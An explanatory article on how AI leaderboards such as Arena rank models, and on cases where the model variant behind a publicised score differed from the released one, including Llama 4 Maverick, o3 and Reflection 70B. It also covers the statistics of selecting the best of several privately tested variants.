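# Specially tuned AI model variants and the integrity of public model comparisons

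## What exactly is ranked when AI models are compared in public?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compare them publicly using leaderboards and tables of test scores. A developer usually makes many versions, or variants, of a model before releasing one. The variant that earned a published result (the evaluated model) can differ from the one people can use (the shipped model). Meta caused a dispute over such a difference in April 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard. According to the leaderboard's operators, Meta had customised that version to suit human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

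Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors to its website vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). People choosing a model also rely on the rankings, and Arena offers separate tables for particular occupations to help them.

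### What lies behind a name

On 22 November 2026, "Gemini 4 Carbon (High)" ranked first on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), with 1,527 points. "Gemini 4 Carbon" is Google's name for a model, and "High" is a setting. The score also depended on several things not shown in either label.

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts in training. Training starts with a huge body of text, and post-training then shapes the model's tone, its helpfulness and what it refuses to do. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints that share all their early training can still be quite different to talk to.

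The same model name can refer to different checkpoints over time. On 27 June 2023, OpenAI's programming interface (API) automatically switched "GPT-4" from a March version to a June version. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, had been pooling the votes for both. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that when the votes were separated, the March version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152. LMSYS cautioned that the voters might have changed over the summer and that the March version had not been compared with the newer models. It put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well. OpenAI later offered a name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", that was meant to point to different versions over time, and the programmer Simon Willison called it risky to build on for that reason.

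Much else can change while the weights stay the same. The system prompt is the instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Sampling settings control how the software picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes. The main one is temperature. At zero, the software picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. The best temperature depends on the scoring rule. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that a higher temperature can lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds but raise the chance that at least one of a hundred does.

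Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points with the "High" setting and at 1,496 without it. Scores also depend on the model's tools and its scaffold, or harness, the software that lets it run code, search the web and try again after an error. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, found that scaffolds have a very large effect on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The test machine can also affect results. Anthropic found that on Terminal-Bench, a set of such tasks, a strict memory limit can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

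A safety filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers, and a developer can tighten it overnight without changing the model's weights. Arena itself has used one, a moderation tool from OpenAI that flagged 3% of user requests, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

The last part is the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests at a network address called the endpoint. To save money, a host may store the weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation. Arena lists Llama 3.1 405B separately at 16 bits and 8 bits per number, and the two entries rank 252nd and 255th. Developers who publish their weights often leave the conversion to outside hosts, and Willison points out that a host can easily get the format for tool use slightly wrong, with results that are hard to diagnose. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*,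 Arena moved its scores for the image generator Cosmos3-Super from an outside host's endpoint to the developer's own in August 2026. It did not change the entry's name.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went through three such changes in the spring of 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were facing extreme delays and internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. On 26 March it shipped a caching change that contained a bug. The Decoder, which gives these dates, reports that Anthropic restored the old effort level on 7 April after complaints that the product felt less intelligent. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to be less wordy. Anthropic wrote that this line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code, and it withdrew the line four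 days later.

The three changes did not alter the models' weights or names. Anthropic said the API was not affected, so a benchmark run through it in those weeks would not have shown the decline. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic did not detect the decline in its own checks at first, partly because its staff were using different builds from the public and partly because its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

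### Three meanings of "the same model"

A claim that the evaluated model and the shipped model are "the same" can mean at least three things.

Two systems have the *same weights* if they load identical numbers. Anyone with both weight files can check this in seconds, but most leading developers do not publish their models' weights.

*Same full configuration* means that the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools, filters and serving software all match.

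Two systems have the *same behaviour* if they both give any particular answer to a prompt with the same probability, however they produce it. The definition has to use probabilities because, as Willison notes, a model's output can vary from run to run even at temperature zero. A consistent difference over many answers is therefore much stronger evidence of different behaviour than a single differing answer.

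Two variants with the same configuration have the same weights and, apart from numerical noise, behave the same way. Variants that share only their weights can behave differently, as Claude Code's users discovered. A well-made 8-bit copy has different weights from the original, yet may be nearly impossible to tell from it in conversation. But nobody can try every prompt, so a finding of "same behaviour" covers only the prompts tested. Two variants could respond alike to recipe and tax questions but differently to requests for help with a weapon.

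Public rankings differ in what they count as one model. Arena tends to list each effort setting separately, and it has renamed entries to show the setting, as with Kimi K3 in July 2026. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI combines results from all effort settings and hosts, keeping the best score on each benchmark, provided that the versions share a name and release date. The same name can therefore refer to one configuration on Arena and to the best scores from several in Epoch AI's index. Arena's rules for early releases require a written promise that the tested model is "identical" to the one to be released, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* does not define the word.

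### How Arena turns votes into ratings

LMSYS grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published LMSYS's first table in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023. It ranked nine models using 4,700 votes collected over about a week, and LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, came first. By November 2026, the text leaderboard alone ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes, and a company had taken over the project.

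The voting has changed little. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking one answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The models' names appear only after this vote, and votes cast once they are visible do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The platform chooses the pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses, so fans of one company cannot simply select its model and vote for it. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations in which a model or company name appeared. Some of the models are unreleased and appear under codenames.

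Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it converts into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings.

To get from votes to ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each contestant has a single number for its strength, and the difference between two numbers fixes the chance that one beats the other. If d is A's rating minus B's, then

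P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If A leads by 37 points, 10^(−37/400) is about 0.81, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.81, or 55%. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The two versions of GPT-4 are 49 points apart, so the higher-rated one has about a 57% chance of beating the other. In November 2026, first and second place are seven points apart, which gives the leader a 51% chance.

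The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with the constant e, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 points. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the formula contains only differences between ratings, and adding 200 points to every model would change no prediction. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena code with a base rating of 1,000. A score of 1,527 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and subtracting a 2023 rating from a 2026 one is safe only if the scale's anchor has not moved.

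Software then searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. In the 2023 version, a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair appears. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) tested several ranking methods and found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons; otherwise a newcomer could look stronger than it was. Weighting addresses part of this problem, but it can't make up for a shortage of votes, which is reflected in the margins of error. In one November 2026 table from Arena, the leader had 1,526 points, give or take 10, from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had 1,522, give or take 5, from 20,779. Arena also publishes the range of ranks that these margins allow, and treats two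 models as tied if their ranges overlap. These two models both had a range of first to third, so they were tied.

Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. It then switched to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the games. This gives steadier ratings but assumes that each contestant stays the same throughout. LMSYS separated the two versions of GPT-4 for this reason, and warned that companies can change the models they host without notice. If the system behind a name changes, the formula still produces a single rating that averages the old and new systems.

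### Tests that developers run themselves

Most other published scores come from fixed benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They are inexpensive to run, anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat them, and, unlike votes, they measure whether an answer is right. But the questions stay the same, so once they leak into training data, a high score may show only memorization. By contrast, LMArena says around 70% of each month's prompts on Arena are new.

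The developer also picks the test configuration. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which, because published results often don't include the prompt and the temperature. Settings differ even between standard software packages. One popular package sets the temperature to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1, and in Epoch AI's tests a single model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, as The Decoder reported.

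On Arena, a developer decides which model to enter and may choose the system prompt, but it has no control over the questions, the opponents or the judges.

### Why developers test variants

Testing variants is ordinary engineering. Post-training yields many candidates, and a developer can't calculate which one people will find clearer or less irritating, so it has to ask them. Blind votes from strangers are good evidence of this, probably better than the opinions of the company's own staff. LMArena says developers learn from these votes which phrasing sounds more helpful, which code users prefer, and what tone feels more human. By Arena's count, the site had run more than 300 pre-release model evaluations by April 2025.

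Variants also differ in speed and cost, and a developer needs to know how much quality it gives up for a faster answer. Anthropic misjudged that tradeoff in Claude Code, and its remedy was to test variants more, with a broader set of tests for every system prompt change and a gradual release.

Problems arise when a result from this process is used as publicity. When many variants are tested, part of the best variant's score may be due to luck. It may also have won on style, with longer or friendlier answers that are no more correct. Or the developer may publish the winner's score and release a different model. These problems need separate remedies. For example, new votes would expose a lucky score, but they would not fix the last problem if voters were still judging the unreleased version.

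## When has the tested model differed from the released one?

Llama 4 Maverick is the best-documented case of a developer publishing one version's score and releasing another. Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025, along with a smaller model, Llama 4 Scout. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. Earlier Llama models had been a standard choice for academics and for hobbyists who run models at home, so the new ones had a large and demanding audience from the first day.

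### The launch of Llama 4 Maverick

Near the top of its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That Elo, or Arena score, put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta's small print also described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

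Both notices were accurate, but neither told readers that the high-scoring version was not the one on offer. The same list of main points ended with an invitation to download Maverick that day. Further down, Meta described Maverick's post-training as light training on example answers, then reinforcement learning on hard prompts, then light training on preferences between answers. The description did not mention a separate chat version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* similarly objected that although Meta had correctly labelled the Arena entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", it had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

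Even careful readers could miss the distinction. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported that Maverick was in second place on Arena, then added a correction saying that the model tested there was not the one Meta had released. He told The Verge that the ranking had really impressed him and that he was annoyed with himself for not reading the small print. He said the score was now worthless to him because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

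Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), an article in a newsletter on AI research, reported that many users found Maverick behaved drastically differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. It described the Arena version's character as "juvenile" and the released model as "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. The newsletter explained the difference by pointing to the line in Meta's announcement about an experimental chat version. According to The Verge, the technology news site TechCrunch was the first outlet to report the discrepancy.

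The detail about the system prompt rules out one innocent explanation, that outside hosts had left out Meta's standard instructions. It does not establish how Meta made the Arena version, which could have had different weights, a special system prompt or both. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* pointed out that Meta did not explain this in the announcement.

### What Arena published

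Two days after the launch, Arena responded in a statement, which Willison reproduced. It said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and would add the version of Maverick on Hugging Face, where Meta had published the weights. It wrote that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model. Arena promised to change its rules.

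Arena's complaint was therefore about disclosure. Its rules did not explicitly forbid customised versions, as The Verge and heise online both noted, and Arena had listed the entry under a name that ended in "Experimental". These facts suggest that Meta broke no rule, but they do little to show that the announcement wasn't misleading, since someone choosing a model would read the announcement and not Arena's policy.

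The published battles included the prompts, both answers and the votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Beebom's reviewer also read the battles and was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers the reviewer found overly wordy and often incorrect, but gave no count of the errors. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth, so style accounted for part of its lead over its closest rivals.

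The released version, officially "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct", was ranked separately and stood 32nd by 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that this was behind older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Decoder warned against reading too much into Maverick's fall of thirty places. The differences in score between neighbouring models were often marginal, and the same table ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rank 32 is therefore a poor guide to how useful Maverick was. But the experimental version did much better than the released one on whatever Arena measures, and the warning matters less for that comparison because both were on the same leaderboard in the same month, with the same kind of voter and the same formula.

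Other tests gave a better picture of the released Maverick, which was a respectable model but not the version that had come second on Arena. It scored 49 on an index of seven benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53. This roughly matched Meta's claim that Maverick's results were comparable to DeepSeek V3's on reasoning and coding.

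### Meta's explanation

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Researchers later identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Arena before the launch. Gabriel described the Arena entry as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena", and said Meta had now released its open version. She confirmed that there were two versions but did not explain why Meta had used the score of one to advertise the other.

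Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of public benchmarks. He wrote, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to the software at various hosts, which he expected to take several days to get right.

Some evidence supports what Al-Dahle said about the hosts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documentation, compared how much text the models could take in at once on different services. Meta gave a limit of 10 million tokens (pieces of words) for Scout, but Amazon's Bedrock service offered 3.5 million and Cloudflare initially offered 131,000. Scoring methods also varied. Scout's index on Artificial Analysis rose from 36 to 43 when the site began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid answer to multiple-choice questions.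 Early testers of Llama 4 could easily have got poor results for reasons unrelated to its weights.

Faulty hosting may also have contributed to Maverick's worst results, and Interconnects suspected it was behind some of the strangest scores. On Fiction.live's test of long-story comprehension, Maverick got 28% of answers right at 120,000 tokens, against 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But hosting can't explain the gap on Arena, because Meta had already acknowledged that the high-scoring entry was a different version.

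### LeCun's account

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed Llama 4's results in a Financial Times interview, Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, as he was leaving the company to found a start-up. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, posted in January 2026, quotes him as admitting in the interview that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had run different models on different tests to get better scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

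These words can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that Meta used the experimental version for Arena and the released version for everything else. The public had known that since April 2025. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reads the remark this way and notes that the practice came to light almost immediately after the launch.

On the broad reading of the quoted remarks, Meta also picked different versions for different standard tests, such as mathematics and coding tests. That would be a new and more serious charge. Meta's documentation attributes those results to the models it released and does not mention an experimental version. The remarks do not specify which benchmarks or versions were involved. The figures from Artificial Analysis fit the narrow reading better, since the released Maverick performed about as well as Meta had claimed.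 However, a score inflated by a few points on one test could go unnoticed in an index of seven.

LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, and he was criticizing the company he had worked for. But Al-Dahle, not LeCun, ran generative AI at Meta, and LeCun was leaving when he gave the interview. His remark is good evidence that people inside Meta regarded the results as improper, though weaker evidence about which scores were affected.

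*The Llama 4 Herd* recommends keeping the claims in Meta's announcement, including the Arena score of 1,417, separate from the results in Meta's technical documentation. It also recommends that anyone reporting a result name the exact file tested and, ideally, its revision. It lists two downloads of the instruction-tuned Maverick, which differ in numerical precision, but neither is the version that came second on Arena.

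### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced it in December 2024 and changed it before releasing it on 16 April 2025.

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and keeps some of the puzzles from the public. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation reported that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 of these withheld puzzles when it produced six samples for each. With 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%. Earlier models had done far worse, with GPT-4o reaching 5%.

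ARC Prize later estimated that these results cost $26 a puzzle at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the other. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

ARC Prize tested o3 again after the April release and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize declined to rank that result because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier.

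OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, which the foundation now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize listed four further differences:

- The preview handled only text, while the released model could also take in images.
- OpenAI did not offer the public as much computing per question as the preview had used.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training. It did not train the released model directly on them, though that model had probably met some of them online.
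- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much each one contributed to the gap. Computing clearly mattered, because the preview gained 12 points when given more, and the released model gained 12 points between low and medium effort. Missing answers also played a small part, since the released model returned only 93 of 100 answers at medium effort and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the model would have scored 60%, still 16 points below the preview's lower-compute setting.

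Disclosure in this case was very different from disclosure in Maverick's. In December, OpenAI had not yet released an o3 that anyone could confuse with the preview. ARC Prize published the number of samples and the cost, and disclosed that OpenAI had trained on its puzzles, although OpenAI gave no further details of that training. On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize put a notice at the top of its December article saying that the public model was not the one it had tested.

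Around the same time, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a livestream that the company had made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general. Zhou said it was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and that its benchmark results might differ as a result, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. The explanation is reasonable, since few customers would pay thousands of dollars for one answer. The confusion arose mostly because OpenAI used the name "o3" for both models, so the famous scores from December seemed to describe the product that went on sale in April.

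### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models solved less than 2% of them. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a great deal of computing on each problem. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April, the model solved about 10%.

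As on ARC-AGI, the tested model seems to have differed from the released one, but the evidence here is weaker. Epoch AI said the gap might exist because OpenAI used better scaffolding, used more computing power, or ran the test on a different set of problems. An earlier edition of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and the one Epoch AI used had 290. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, notes that both the model and the test could have changed since December.

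Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, suggest that the test setup alone can make a large difference. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems at high reasoning effort when prompted to use a Python tool, which lets a model run code. Epoch AI got 11% at the same effort setting with its own scaffolding. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes the gap to how the testers drew out the model's abilities. If the test setup can produce a 21-point gap, the 15-point gap for o3 does not by itself show that the model changed. OpenAI's own confirmation is stronger evidence of that.

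Most people remembered the 25% figure, but OpenAI had also published a lower bound in December. According to BusinessGhana, that lower bound matched what Epoch AI later found, so OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result.

OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and commissioned 300 problems for it. Epoch AI explained this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and conceded that it had not communicated OpenAI's role clearly enough. Many of the mathematicians who contributed learned of that role only when it became public. This isn't evidence that OpenAI inflated o3's score, but it gave outsiders a reason to want an independent result, which turned out to be lower than OpenAI's.

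### Reflection 70B

The developers acknowledged two versions of Maverick and of o3, whereas the dispute over Reflection 70B was about whether the high-scoring model existed.

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024 as the best open model in the world. He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

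Anyone could download the weights, so outsiders tested the model within days. Artificial Analysis found that it did worse on MMLU than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposedly based on. Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload, and gave some testers access to a private endpoint instead. The model there did better, though not as well as announced. Artificial Analysis pointed out that it could not verify which model it was testing without seeing the weights. Users then reported signs that the endpoint was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

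Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account in October 2024. He denied that the endpoint had served another company's model, and released weights and code so others could repeat the tests. He also reported a bug in his scoring code that had raised the results on GSM8K and another mathematics test.

By Chaudhary's account, the gap had at least two causes, faulty files and faulty scoring. If the users were right about Claude, there was a third, and it would be the most serious of any case here because a company would have been presenting a competitor's model as its own. The public evidence for this was the endpoint's answers, which are suggestive but not conclusive. The files people downloaded in September, however, certainly did not produce the announced scores.

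### Gemini Deep Think

Google was more open about a similar gap in 2025. In July, an advanced version of its Gemini model with a mode called Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 1 August, Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. It said that the product was a variation of the gold-medal model, which had taken hours on hard problems. The product was faster but reached only bronze-medal level on the 2025 problems in Google's own tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians.

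Google released a different version for much the same practical reason as OpenAI did with o3, because a model that thinks for hours is poorly suited to everyday use. But Google included the released version's lower result in the launch announcement, so customers did not have to wait for someone outside the company to measure the difference.

### The cases compared

The cases differ most in what a customer could have known on release day. Google stated the gap plainly. OpenAI confirmed that o3 had changed, but left most of the measuring to others. Meta mentioned its experimental version in wording that even specialists overlooked. Reflection 70B came with no warning, and its makers offered explanations only after outside tests had failed. It is also the only case that might have involved a wholly undisclosed substitution, which its makers deny.

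| Case | Version behind the publicised score | Version the public received | Disclosure | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on Arena | Experimental version customised for chat | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct | Small print at launch, 5 April 2025; Arena's statement two days later | 2nd place against 32nd |
| o3 on ARC-AGI | Preview from December 2024, with 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle | A different model, tuned for products and with less computing | Test conditions in December 2024; change of model at release in April 2025 | 76% and 88% against 41% and 53% |
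| o3 on FrontierMath | Preview with heavy use of computing | The released o3, in Epoch AI's own setup | Heavy computing and a lower score in December 2024; change of model in April 2025 | Over 25% against about 10%, possibly on different problems |
| Reflection 70B on MMLU | Disputed | Weights published in September 2024 | None at launch; Chaudhary's account in October 2024 | 89.9% announced; the download scored below Llama 3.1 70B |
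| Gemini Deep Think on the Mathematical Olympiad | Version that reasoned for hours | Faster variation for subscribers | In the product announcement, 1 August 2025 | Gold-medal against bronze-medal level |

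## How much does privately testing many variants raise a score?

A developer that tests several variants on Arena and publishes only the best result will, on average, report a higher score than one that tests a single variant. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants. Part of the gain is luck. If a developer tested 50 identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each, the top copy would score about 14 points too high by chance, and that advantage would gradually disappear with more votes. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between variants. If the variants differ in strength by a plausible amount, the best of 27 will be about 40 points stronger than the average one, and more votes won't remove that lead.

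In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) revealed Meta's 27 private variants and treated all of the gain from private testing as inflation. Arena replied that only the part due to luck was a distortion, and that this part was small.

### How the researchers counted private variants

The researchers assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena appeared to remove private models' battles before releasing its data, so the researchers could not use these records to detect private testing. Instead, they wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles from Arena between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Arena does not count votes from such conversations, and as a further precaution the script voted only for ties.

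When an anonymous model's answers consistently named a company, the researchers attributed the model to that company. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. They found another 16 from Meta in about 500 more battles on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. They could not identify the makers of 14 other models.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Several private entries identified themselves as ChatGPT, but their names showed that they belonged to Arena's own research. The amount of evidence also varied. The model codenamed "kronus" identified itself as Meta's 73 times, whereas "unicorn-engine-4" and "unicorn-engine-7" did so once each. The count may also be too low, because a sample of 150 battles a day could easily miss a variant. The researchers found six private models from Cohere. Arena later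 said it had tested nine for the company since January, but its count covered about one more month.

Arena's response did not dispute the figure of 27. But the 27 may have included versions of both Maverick and Scout, so the figure does not show how many candidates Meta had for any one place on the leaderboard.

Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The paper discloses this in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. The study grew out of a complaint that one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. Cohere therefore had something to gain from the criticism, and Arena from rebutting it, but the calculations below do not depend on trusting either.

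### Two tests on the live leaderboard

The researchers had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants, so they ran a test with Cohere's models. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong final candidates in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

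The paper left out the margins of error. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gave the identical copies' scores as 1,069, plus or minus 27, and 1,054, plus or minus about 20. The lower score is two points above the paper's figure. Arena noted that the ranges overlap and concluded that the gap was ordinary statistical noise.

A direct calculation gives the same answer as the rough test of overlapping ranges. If these are 95% margins, the standard error of the difference (the typical gap due to chance alone) is about 17 points. The observed gap was 15 or 17 points, and two identical copies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

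Arena was therefore right that the test exposed no fault in its ratings, but the researchers' point doesn't depend on one. Identical copies get different scores by chance, so a developer who is allowed to keep the higher score benefits. With margins this wide, the higher of the two scores will be about 7 points too high on average.

The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B variants is harder to judge because neither side published margins of error for it. If the margins were about as wide as those for the smaller model, the gap was slightly more than two standard errors. The variants probably differed in strength, but one comparison of this kind isn't enough to determine by how much.

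### The luck in a winning score

Suppose a developer submits N copies of one model, and each receives n votes against opponents of equal strength. A vote between equals is like the toss of a fair coin. In the units that statisticians use to fit the Bradley-Terry model, n such votes leave a standard error of 2/√n. One of those units is worth about 174 Arena points, so

standard error ≈ 347 / √n points

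With 3,000 votes, this comes to 6.3 points. For the top two models in Arena's November 2026 table, the formula gives 95% margins of 10 and 5 points, which match the margins Arena published.

The winner among identical copies is the one with the luckiest votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of N errors averages κ standard errors, where κ depends only on N. κ is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 copies gains an average of 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points. Because κ grows slowly, going from 10 copies to 50 adds less than 5 points.

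An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the same gain at 17.7 points. It replaces κ with the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high when N is as small as 50. Arena's simulation, which started from real Arena votes, gave about 11 points. The two estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by less than 7 points.

A 14-point lead gives a model only a 52% chance of winning a battle, so a user would hardly notice it. The lead matters more for publicity, since only 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026.

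A developer can also benefit from luck with a single variant if it publishes the result only when it is good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through the case of a new version that is truly worse than the old one by one standard error. The new version will still look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.5 standard errors on average, or nearly 10 points with 3,000 votes. Limiting the number of variants would not prevent this, but publishing every result would.

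### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena's main defence was that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so "selection bias quickly goes to zero." This is sound in principle, because luck in the test votes doesn't affect the new ones. How quickly the bias shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the test votes in the calculation. If it does, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. A winner with 14 points of luck from 3,000 test votes would still have about 7 points at 6,000 total votes, and 1.4 at 30,000. If Arena discarded the test votes at release, the new score would contain none of that luck, but it would be less precise at first.

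Luck inflates a score most at launch, which is also when the score gets the most attention. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the paper, assumed that each model had at least 3,000 battles. But according to Arena's public response, it had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes each, the luckiest of 50 identical copies would have a score about 17 points too high.

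As a partial remedy, Arena offered to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. Those votes would halve the boost from luck if the test votes stayed in the calculation. A developer that tested exactly 10 variants would avoid the label, even though luck would raise the best score among 10 identical copies by about 12 points after 2,000 votes.

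### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely test identical copies, so their variants usually differ in quality. How much the score rises depends mostly on how much the variants differ in true strength, and Arena found a real weakness in the paper on this point.

In the paper's best-known simulation, the researchers drew the true scores of imaginary variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 points. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the highest scores. The simulation included no votes. As Arena objected, the result depends entirely on the width of the curve, which the researchers chose rather than measured.

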